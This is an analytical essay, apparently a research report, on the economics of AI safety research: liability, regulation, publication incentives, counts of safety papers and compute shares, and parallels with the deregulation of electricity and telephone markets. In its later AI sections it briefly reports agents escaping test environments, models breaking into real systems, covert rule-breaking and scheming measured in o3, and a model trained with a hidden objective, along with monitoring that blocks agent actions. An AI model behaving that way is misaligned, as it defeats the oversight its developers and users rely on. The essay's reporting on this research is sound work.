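Customers pay for safety when they experience it as quality. For example, a company that uses an AI agent wants it to follow instructions, keep data private and resist hackers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable safety investment for many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It adds that a race can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on its returns compared with other research. According to the paper, the safety research that developers neglect is forward-looking work on unlikely catastrophes.

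Developers who care about their reputation have a reason to do safety research that outsiders can see, such as published methods and safeguards against failures that would make the news. They have less reason to study dangers that few people have heard of, and concern for reputation can discourage a developer from publishing evidence that its own model is dangerous. Developers also share part of their reputation with one another. If an accident at one company made people distrust AI in general, every developer's safety work would protect its rivals too, and free riding would again be a problem.

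Recruitment is probably the best commercial reason to do general research and publish it. Many researchers want to publish because it helps their careers, and some want to work on safety for its own sake. Suppose that 100 researchers would each accept $250,000 a year less to be able to do so. A developer would save $75 million over three years, which would more than cover the missing $60 million. Arrow argued that knowledge leaks out of a company when employees change jobs, but a developer may also have to publish some of its knowledge deliberately to attract researchers. Developers that publish to recruit have reason to favour topics that interest researchers, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. They also have less reason to fund independent research, because the people doing it work for someone else.

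Liability encourages developers to invest in tests, safeguards and records that make them less likely to have to pay damages. Unlike harm that falls on everyone equally, a penalty on the company that caused a catastrophe doesn't cancel out when that company compares joining the race with staying out. In the race example, joining was worth 30 more than staying out. If the company that caused a catastrophe had to pay an extra amount L, joining would cost it 0.5 × 0.4 × L more on average, so a penalty above 150 would keep it out. This works only if the company and the courts survive the catastrophe.

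Choi and colleagues show that making a developer pay for all the harm it causes isn't always best. If a developer with no competitors earns 100 from a safe system and its customers gain another 300, the developer receives a quarter of the benefits. It will therefore choose the best release date for society if it also pays for a quarter of the harm. If it has competitors, it may release too early even when it pays that share.

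Liability gives developers much less reason to do general safety research. If a method would prevent accidents at five companies, it saves each company only its own damages, so each still has an incentive to wait for another to develop it. Liability could also discourage a developer from investigating a danger, if lawyers could later use the results to show that the company knew about it.

Rules can create demand for safety evidence, as in the licence version of the project. That demand favours research on how to measure danger and lets specialist companies sell tests to several developers. Common rules may also suit developers that want to invest more in safety but fear falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this is one reason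 companies might support regulation that binds all of them.

The "state of the art" standard in the EU's Code of Practice gives a developer another reason to publish a better test, because matching it could be expensive for rivals, while the developer has already paid for the work. But the developer may also have to keep using the test, even if it delays a later release. A company that expects its next model to do badly on a new test therefore has a reason to keep the test secret. Rules also create little demand for research into dangers that regulators haven't yet asked about.

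## How much safety research do developers do, and has competition reduced it?

Frontier developers don't publish full accounts of what they spend on safety research. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors gave no figure, although Anthropic wrote in it that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Outsiders have to estimate the amount from published papers, staff numbers and the few details developers release. Most of these measures have risen since 2023. It is much less clear whether safety research has kept pace with developers' other research, or whether it would have grown faster with less competition.

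### Counting papers

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, had to write its own before it could track the field, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the source of the best-known early estimate, found that safety made up about 2% of all AI research between 2017 and 2022, even after the number of safety papers had grown by 315%. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype* put the share at 5% for American authors between 2017 and 2021.

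ETO's 2% figure is a poor guide to frontier developers today. It mostly covers the years before ChatGPT, and it includes topics such as algorithmic bias and methods for explaining a model's decisions. Universities and public institutes also dominate the field under this definition. ETO's *AI safety* puts Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford at the top of its list of organisations for 2019 to 2024.

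Two later studies looked at the companies more directly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams read the papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and kept those about preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to sort generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most recent count, also used an AI model, on the title and abstract of every paper at the three main machine learning conferences.

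| Count | Period | Safety papers | What it counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2017–2022 | About 30,000, or 2% of AI research | A broad field that includes bias, explanation and data poisoning |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 – July 2024 | 80 from three companies | Work on large-scale misuse and accidents |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 – March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439, or 12% | Safety and reliability, before and after release |
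| Conference papers | 2019–2026 | 2,328 of 55,794, or 4.2% | Frontier safety and misalignment, but not fairness or truthfulness |

These totals differ mostly because they use different definitions. Strauss and colleagues, for example, count fine-tuning and training on human feedback as alignment research, and a company needs both to turn a raw model into a product people will pay for. Their 12% therefore includes a lot of work that developers would do even if they cared only about sales. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies were concentrating their research on alignment and testing before release, while interest in problems that appear after release, such as bias, had declined.

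Delaney and colleagues also asked which subjects companies have little incentive to study. They named three:

- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour
- the risks from many AI systems interacting
- systems that are safe by design, for example because a formal proof limits what they can do

The conference papers show a similar pattern. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of them and alignment training for 457. Only 45 deal with interactions between AI systems and five with model organisms. But conference papers are unrepresentative of company research, because much of it appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts.

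The conference count is most useful for its trend, because it uses the same definition every year. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, though one of the three 2026 conferences has not yet taken place.

Frontier developers contributed only a small part of this growth. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, since some papers may be counted more than once. The dedicated safety organisations and funders that the project tracks, which include these companies, contributed to five of the nine safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the new work comes from researchers elsewhere, so the rising share is good evidence that the subject has become popular but weak evidence that competing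 companies do more safety research.

### Computing power and staff

The best figure from inside a frontier developer is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a single week, July 13–20, 2026. The estimate includes work on alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

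Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative, because it counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people. But evaluation includes tests that Anthropic must run before releasing a model, so some of the 6% is probably compliance testing.

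Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Soni and The Indian Express report that safety received 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing power. Soni's version has more support, but if EconoTimes is right, the 12% doesn't measure safety research.

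Safety research also gets a smaller share of a developer's total computing power than of its research computing power, because much of the total serves customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If half of that went to AI research, which is a guess, and the July week was typical, safety research would have used about $270 million of computing power in six months, or 3% of the total.

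In 2024, a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio called for a much larger share, at least a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's own economic model, a laboratory puts 5% of its computing power into safety. This figure is not evidence for Anthropic's estimate, because it is an assumption and covers all computing power rather than the part used for research.

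Estimates of safety staff cover the whole field rather than frontier developers alone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people were doing technical AI safety research in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. The number doing other safety work, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. Technical safety research was still small compared with Anthropic alone, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

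### Closed teams and delayed papers

The best-known evidence of decline comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised amount.

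OpenAI replied that it was integrating the team's members into its other research groups, and co-founder John Schulman took over its alignment research. This answers the charge that OpenAI had stopped alignment research, but not the charge that it broke its promise about computing power.

The promise was also less generous than it sounds, because it applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023. If that computing power had then doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while safety's share fell from 20% in 2023 to 2.5% in 2026.

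OpenAI has since closed at least two other teams connected to safety. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left partly because he wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

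These two closures are weak evidence about the amount of safety research, because neither team mainly did technical work. Closing a team may not reduce research if its members continue the same work elsewhere. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can object when managers want to move people to the next product. The Superalignment closure is therefore more serious, because that team's main complaint was about resources.

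The evidence on Google DeepMind concerns what it publishes rather than how much research it does. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish papers and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months so that rivals wouldn't benefit. Google DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research and that its teams could still publish under the new policies. The newspaper also reported that the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said that it gives the affected company time to fix the flaws before publication.

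If the report is accurate, the embargo is the most direct sign that competition affects what developers share. Economists expect competing companies to limit spillovers such as papers that help rivals. But the policy covers generative AI research in general, and delaying a paper about making models more capable might even improve safety. Google DeepMind also published a long paper on its safety research plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in the same month. The embargo could still do harm if it delays safety methods that rivals need, since developers may release several new models in six months.

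In late 2026, OpenAI did the opposite with some of its internal measurements and published a graph of how well successive models predict text, which reveals the progress of its early-stage training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that the graph gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. So a company under competitive pressure will sometimes publish information that helps its rivals, although this graph measures capability and is not itself safety research.

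### More safety work in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that safety research has grown also comes from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The increase came from new staff and from existing researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident in July.

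OpenAI doesn't give the number of weeks, so the 77% could be growth from a high or a low level. But it reports that safety and alignment had the largest absolute increase of any major research area. If safety began the year as a smaller area than average, it must have grown faster than research overall, and its share of documented research time must have risen.

Much of this work may protect OpenAI's own systems. After agents escape their test environment, the urgent task is to build better barriers and monitoring, which helps rivals only if OpenAI publishes what it learned. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate this protective work from general research.

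Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is a clearer example of product protection. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent takes it, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Staff also review about 50 high-priority cases a week, according to Business Today. The system protects Anthropic, and perhaps its customers, but a rival can't use it. The published results help outsiders a little, because other developers can compare their own monitoring against them.

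Developers have also published general research, including two methods that any developer can try and that were not tied to a single product. In March 2025 Anthropic described how it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three did. This is research on model organisms, one of the subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. In September 2025 OpenAI and the non-profit Apollo Research published a method of training models not to scheme against their users. In their tests it cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of cases to 0.4%, although they warned that the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

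AI systems may also be making this kind of research cheaper. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an open-ended safety research problem to nine AI agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

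The result covers only one problem, which Anthropic chose. AI agents are much better suited to tasks with a clear score than to deciding which dangers to study. But if the result holds more widely, cheaper research would weaken the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, a $100 million project saved each of the five developers $40 million. If the project cost $30 million instead, any one of them could pay for all of it and still gain $10 million. The same agents also make capability research cheaper, however, so safety research could grow a great deal and still fall behind.

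### Researchers outside the companies

Growth in the companies' own safety research doesn't replace independent research, which needs access to the models, some legal protection, and funding from someone other than the developer.

Outside researchers can study open models most easily, because they can look at the models' internal workings and retrain them. With a closed model, most outsiders can only send requests and read the answers, which is enough to find many failures but not to study their causes. This kind of access also doesn't include the most capable models, which developers often use internally before releasing them.

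Some outsiders get much deeper access by agreement. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report's section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and question framing of a staff survey. The review is good evidence that an outsider with privileged access can publish an unfavourable result, but weaker evidence that independent research is secure, because Anthropic decided whom to invite and need not invite outsiders again.

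Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could find problems that no outside user would see, but their main job would be oversight. Whether they could also do research would depend on how much time they had and whether they could choose their own questions.

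Testing a model's safeguards requires trying to get around them, which developers' terms of service often forbid. Researchers without an agreement with the developer could lose access or, in principle, be sued if they break those terms. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers should promise not to sue people who test in good faith and should not suspend their accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Some developers offer protection for security research, but a promise that covers software flaws may not cover someone who gets a model to explain how to grow a virus.

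A legal promise also does little for researchers who can't afford the work, and specialist funding is narrow. In the conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in ten and eight. A change of priorities at Open Philanthropy could therefore affect a large part of the specialist field at once. Most safety papers credit none of the funders that the project tracks, so their authors probably rely on universities, government grants or companies.

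Developers also support outside research when their staff co-author papers led by other organisations. Other organisations led 65 of the 107 conference papers with Google DeepMind co-authors. A company co-author may bring expertise and access that an outsider lacks. But these papers are only partly independent, since the company can usually review what its staff publish.

### What caused the changes?

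Developers' growing budgets could explain much of the increase in safety research. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If half of this spending went to research in both years, and safety's share of that research spending fell from 12% to 6%, spending on safety would still have risen from about $140 million to $270 million. A critic could correctly say that Anthropic had halved its relative effort, even though its safety work had almost doubled.

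Regulation probably had little to do with the growth in published research. The share of conference papers about safety nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, before any American frontier AI law existed. Researchers also submit papers months before a conference, so many of the 2026 papers describe work done before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 creates demand for testing but not for general research. The law may have increased compliance work inside the companies, but that work seldom appears in papers.

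Incidents are the best explanation for the recent change at OpenAI, because the growth sped up after a particular event and OpenAI itself links the two. But other causes are possible, since Illinois passed its audit law in the same month and OpenAI was already hiring safety researchers before July. A comparison with a similar company that had no incident would help, but models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real systems in 2026, and those companies have not published comparable data on staff time.

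The evidence is mixed on whether competition has reduced safety research. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it needs "a continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. A safety project that delayed a release would therefore reduce its sales. thezvi concludes from the public filing that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. Yet Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to the same filing. The available figures also suggest that safety research grew at both Anthropic and OpenAI while they were competing fiercely.

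That growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition has reduced the total amount of safety research since 2023. But the total could still have been higher without competition. Testing that would require knowing how much research the same developers would have done with fewer or weaker rivals, and no existing comparison shows this.

Comparing the companies and universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample would not isolate the effect of selling AI models, because universities differ from companies in many other ways. They have less computing power, reward publication, and rarely have a product to protect. If university researchers studied neglected dangers more than the companies did, any of these differences could be the reason.

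The effect of competition would be easier to test if each developer regularly published the share of its research that goes to safety. Anthropic has proposed that other developers publish measurements like its own. Researchers could then see whether a developer cut safety's share when a rival overtook it, and whether developers with a comfortable lead behaved differently. They still couldn't be sure that competition caused a cut, because a developer that falls behind may also be short of money. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety research, because a developer could otherwise double its reported share by reclassifying the training that makes its products more reliable.

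## What happened to research when electricity and telephone markets were opened?

Electricity and telephone markets allow a before-and-after comparison that isn't available for frontier AI. After governments opened these markets to competition, the former monopolies mostly cut their research, sometimes severely, but other firms often did more.

### How a monopoly paid for research

An American electricity company was traditionally the only supplier in its area. A regulator set its prices to cover its reasonable costs plus a return on its investments. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that profit under this system depends on the capital the company has "prudently invested" rather than on how efficiently it operates. When the regulator accepted research as a reasonable cost, customers paid for it through their bills.

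Suppose a monopoly with 10 million customers wants to spend $100 million on research. If the regulator agrees, the company can recover the full cost by charging each customer $10 more. Then the market opens, and a rival that does no research offers the same electricity for $10 less. The first company has to absorb the cost or lose customers. It will still pay for research that saves it more than $100 million, but it can no longer afford a project that mostly benefits the rest of the industry.

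The telephone monopoly funded research in a similar way. Local telephone companies paid a fee to their parent company, AT&T, which used part of it to fund Bell Labs, the laboratory that invented the transistor. In 1982 the local companies paid about $465 million for fundamental research and systems engineering. John Rowell, a former Bell researcher quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991), called this "a tax on telephone bills". He thought its great advantage was stable, long-term funding.

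Regional monopolies also had little reason to keep their findings from one another, because an electricity company in Ohio lost no customers when one in Texas used its research.

### The fall in American electricity research

A 1992 federal law let states open their electricity markets much further. California was the first large state to pass a law doing so, in 1996, and put it into effect starting in 1998, according to Technology's Stories' *Fifteen Years Later, Whither Restructuring in the American Electric Utility System*. Restructuring usually meant that utilities sold their power plants, generators competed in a wholesale market, and customers could choose their supplier. Monopolies kept the wires because, as *Electricity Restructuring* explains, competition had become practical among power plants but not among networks.

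Sanyal and Cohen (2009), in *Powering Progress*, studied research at 195 utilities between 1990 and 2000. States restructured their electricity markets at different speeds, so at any given time some utilities faced competition and others didn't. Comparing states helps separate the effect of restructuring from anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a change in fuel prices. Cohen and Sanyal (2005) had used the same differences between states in *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, which covered all the major investor-owned utilities from 1989 to 1997.

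Utilities' total spending on research fell by 78.6% after restructuring, equivalent to one utility cutting its research spending from $10 million a year to about $2.1 million.

Sanyal and Cohen found that companies cut research spending sharply at the very start of the process of opening markets, or even when they only expected it. Spending recovered once companies could see what the new system would look like, then fell again when the state passed its law. More competition, or the expectation of it, also reduced spending.

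Companies made the early cuts before customers could leave, so departing customers can't have been the cause. Companies may have been preparing to compete on price. They may also have doubted that a future regulator would let them recover the cost of a long project. Spending recovered temporarily when the rules became clearer, even though competition was closer, which suggests that uncertainty was part of the problem.

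Changes in utilities' research on reducing pollution also hint that competition was not the only cause of the fall in research. Sanyal (2004), in *Powering a Green Progress*, found that deregulation reduced this research while effective competition increased it. Deregulation had the larger effect, and a 1% rise in overall market competition went with a 1.1% fall in environmental research. The positive effect of effective competition doesn't fit well with the later finding that competition reduced research in general. Environmental research may be a special case, but the result is a reason not to treat deregulation and competition as the same thing.

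The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's joint laboratory, was particularly vulnerable. Utilities set it up in the early 1970s and funded it through contributions that regulators generally let them recover from customers. Contributions fell in the 1990s as utilities prepared for competition, and the institute began to let members pay for individual programmes instead of the whole package. This made membership more attractive to utilities that wanted results they could use soon, but it made long-term work harder to fund because each member could leave others to pay for it. A cut in contributions does more damage than an equal cut in a company's private research, since every member loses the results.

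### Collapse and recovery in Britain

Britain opened its electricity market earlier and more abruptly. The Central Electricity Generating Board had a monopoly on producing and transmitting electricity in England and Wales until 1990, when the government split it into three generating companies and one transmission company. Generators then competed in a wholesale market, while regional companies kept their monopolies over the local networks.

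Jamasb and Pollitt (2015), in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, describe very large falls in public and private research after the break-up. By 2000 the successor companies were filing far fewer patents, and later they filed almost none. Foreign companies bought most of Britain's fossil-fuel power stations, and their British subsidiaries lost the capacity to do research.

Private research spending is hard to measure, partly because companies in a competitive market keep it secret. Jamasb and Pollitt's clearest figures are for the European Union as a whole, in 2004 prices.

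| Source of electricity research spending | 1985 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies | €3,774 million | €1,063 million | −72% |
| National governments | €4,692 million | €1,916 million | −59% |
| European Union | €557 million | €425 million | −24% |
| Equipment manufacturers | About €7,900 million | About €7,900 million | None |

Competition between electricity companies can't easily explain why governments cut their own research by 59%. In Britain, government energy research was already falling by 1980, ten years before privatisation. Much of it had been nuclear research, which collapsed permanently when Britain stopped building nuclear power stations. The end of nuclear building probably also explains some of the fall in company spending. Stopping may have been sensible, and Jamasb and Pollitt cite an estimate that it accounted for a third of the benefits of privatisation.

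Equipment manufacturers also do research, so the electricity companies' cuts don't represent the whole industry. Total spending in the table fell by a third, less than half as much as the electricity companies' own spending. A study that Jamasb and Pollitt cite found that European energy patents increased between 1995 and 2007, while the electricity companies' share of them fell from 30% to 3%. Research had moved to firms that sold turbines, cables and solar panels to many customers and could earn money from a better product.

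But American manufacturers seem to have innovated less after deregulation. Sanyal and Ghosh studied about 1,800 of them and found that innovation fell by around 20% after the 1992 law. Jamasb and Pollitt are sceptical, because Sanyal and Ghosh don't explain why innovation had risen by about 50% in the six years before the law.

Jamasb and Pollitt's earlier paper, *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, found that research had become more productive even as spending fell. This is plausible, since a monopoly that recovers its costs has little reason to drop a disappointing project. So a 72% fall in spending doesn't mean that society lost 72% of the research's value. But the higher productivity doesn't show that the remaining spending was enough, because companies under pressure are likely to keep the projects that pay off soonest, which would make research look more productive for a few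 years whether or not the abandoned projects were good.

Research spending began to recover in the local networks. Ofgem, the energy regulator, controls how much revenue the network companies can collect. From 2005, its Innovation Funding Initiative let them recover from customers up to 90% of what they spent on innovation, on spending of up to 1% of turnover. A company with a turnover of £400 million could therefore spend £4 million on research and pay only £400,000 of it itself.

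Ofgem then created the Low Carbon Networks Fund, worth up to £500 million between 2010 and 2015. This was about £100 million a year, five times the previous annual support. Companies could choose their own small projects but had to compete for money for large ones, and independent experts assessed the bids. Jamasb and Pollitt expected the two schemes to raise the network companies' research spending far above its level before privatisation.

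The generators had no such scheme, and their research spending didn't recover significantly. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were also ageing and needed to connect more wind and solar power. But Jamasb and Pollitt attribute the networks' recovery directly to the regulator, and the timing supports their view.

Companies can neglect research even when they have no rivals. The networks were monopolies throughout, yet they did very little research until Ofgem gave them a way to pay for it. Ofgem's ordinary controls reward companies for cutting costs, and research is easy to cut when its benefits are years away.

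The new money mostly paid for trials of equipment that manufacturers had already developed. Such trials can be very useful to other networks, but they do not replace the long-term research that the old monopoly did. Jamasb and Pollitt would prefer to fund this work from general taxation rather than a charge on electricity bills, because the charge takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, and many of the benefits, such as a cleaner environment, go to everybody. They add that a sudden increase in funding may achieve little at first, because it takes years to train researchers and build laboratories.

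### Were competitive nuclear plants less safe?

If companies cut research when they face competition, they might cut safety too. American nuclear power is a good test of this. After restructuring, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would save money by neglecting safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

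*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how various measures of safety changed at reactors that were sold and at those that stayed with regulated utilities. Comparing changes rather than levels matters because the two groups might have differed from the start. For example, if incidents fell from ten a year to eight at the sold reactors and stayed at seven at the others, the sales would seem to have prevented two incidents a year, even though the sold reactors still had more.

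She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also generated more electricity. Her shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Even this weaker conclusion contradicts the prediction that owners facing competition would let safety decline.

The likely reason is that a reactor in a competitive market earns money only when it is running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down. Many safety problems force a shutdown, so preventing them protects the owner's revenue. A regulated utility had a weaker incentive because its profits depended less on how much the reactor ran. Benson cites a study by Davis and Wolfram that found large increases in the share of time the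 sold reactors operated.

The federal nuclear regulator supervised both groups of reactors, so Hausman's comparison doesn't show what competitive owners would do without strict safety rules. It also doesn't show whether the risk of a catastrophic accident fell, because no American reactor had one in these years and a company could reduce common faults without reducing that risk. Hausman also notes that the reactors are ageing and that some may have trouble staying profitable, which could change their owners' incentives.

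A reactor owner could also have good reasons to spend more on operating safety and less on safety research. It keeps most of the benefit of maintaining its pumps well, because its own reactor stays open, but it shares the benefit of research into a safer design with every other reactor owner.

### The break-up of the Bell System

The Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, controlled more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States, about 85% of long-distance service, and 82% of the telephone equipment market. In 1974 the Justice Department sued, alleging that Bell used its control of local lines to shut out rivals in the other two markets. AT&T agreed to settle in January 1982, and the local companies became independent two years later.

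*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) measures this impact using patents. It compares 232 narrow groups of technologies in which Bell had been active before the lawsuit with closely related groups in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets followed almost the same trend until 1982 and then diverged.

| Measure, 1982 to 1990 | Estimated effect of the break-up |
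|---|---|
| All patents by American inventors in Bell's fields | +19%, or about 1,065 a year |
| Patents by Bell's successor companies | −24%, or about 107 a year |
| Highly cited patents by Bell's successor companies | +37%, or about 16 a year |
| Variety of technologies with new patents | +7% |

Variety here means the number of the patent office's narrowest categories that had at least one new patent in a year. Within the group for telephone exchanges, for example, voicemail and automatic redialling are separate categories. Leaving out Bell's own patents raises the increase in variety to 8.9%, so other companies were responsible for it. New patents also cited Bell's earlier work less often, which suggests that inventors were moving in new directions. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that Bell had been trying too few approaches.

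Watzinger and Schnitzer considered several other explanations for the growth in patents. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending, from about 4% of sales to 6%, which suggests that companies weren't just patenting more of the same inventions to protect themselves from new rivals. Changes in the law on software and data services may explain some of the growth, but patents still grew by 16% when those fields were excluded.

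The figures for Bell itself are less certain because no other company was comparable. Watzinger and Schnitzer instead compared it with a weighted combination of companies with similar patent records, and IBM made up about half of it. The government dropped a separate lawsuit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

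More competitors brought more variety after the Bell break-up, whereas the radio mergers suggested that having fewer owners doesn't necessarily reduce variety. The difference may be that Bell had physically kept rivals off its network. The break-up let in companies that already had ideas, and 63% of the extra patents came from firms that had patented before. AI has no comparable monopoly to break up, so adding a sixth developer to five similar ones would probably change much less.

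Bell had also been slow to use its own inventions, a criticism that the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) repeats. Watzinger and Schnitzer give the example of the answering machine, which a Bell Labs engineer developed in 1934. AT&T kept it secret because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded. Guaranteed funding paid for the invention but gave the company no reason to make it available.

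### What became of Bell Labs' basic research

Patents are a poor measure of basic research, which often produces nothing to patent. Bell Labs seemed to keep up its basic research for several years after the break-up of AT&T, despite widespread fears at the time that it would stop. According to the American Institute of Physics, the laboratory's budget grew from $1.6 billion in 1981 to about $2.9 billion in 1991, well ahead of inflation. The research division still had about 1,200 scientists and received about 10% of the budget, as it had before the break-up.

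Bell Labs did change what its scientists worked on. In July 1990 Arno Penzias, the head of research, told his staff that the era of university-style research was over. Bell Labs planned to move money from the physical sciences to software, which would shrink physics by 15–20% over about five years. It also became more protective of its discoveries. Under the monopoly, it had given away the transistor, partly to avoid antitrust lawsuits. One laboratory head said in 1991 that it now "aggressively protects its intellectual property".

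A budget total would not have shown either change. Linn Mollenauer's work is an example of what could be lost. He spent about ten years studying a type of light pulse that keeps its shape in optical fibre, which seemed remote from any product. Then British researchers invented a new kind of amplifier that made his pulses a practical way to send signals across an ocean. A manager looking for quick results might have stopped him years earlier.

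Bell Labs made its deeper cuts later. It had 300 to 400 researchers in the physical sciences in the late 1970s and about 60 doing basic research in them by 2001, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). By 2008 only four scientists remained in its fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008). Managers denied that basic research had ended. One said that about 20% of the laboratory's 850 staff were still doing research with no set direction, according to Feder's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008), though Feder found that most of the work now served the business.

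Watzinger and Schnitzer are more optimistic, noting that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards. But their data end in 1990, the year of Penzias's announcement, and much of that work relied on people and equipment that the monopoly had paid for. Such earlier investment can sustain a laboratory's research for years. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* likewise declared at the end of the 1990s that the laboratory had recovered its leading position, shortly before its parent company's finances collapsed.

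The break-up can't be the only cause of the decline. AT&T split again in 1996, and the telecommunications industry crashed around 2001. IBM, Xerox, General Electric and other large companies also cut back their laboratories, although none of them had lost a telephone monopoly. Industry's share of basic physics papers fell from about 10% in 1988 to less than 3% in 2005, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science*. Bell Labs might have lost much of its basic research anyway, though probably more slowly if customers had still been paying for it.

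### What AI developers never had

Opening a market usually brought in rivals and ended guaranteed funding at about the same time, so their effects on research are hard to separate. Kim and colleagues, cited by Jamasb and Pollitt, studied 70 electricity generators in 15 countries and found that, of the reforms, creating a wholesale market was associated with the largest fall in research. The fall may reflect competition, but a wholesale market also replaces prices that cover a generator's costs with prices that may not. The British networks are the best evidence that the funding rule matters apart from competition, because their research changed when the rule did and they had no rivals before or after.

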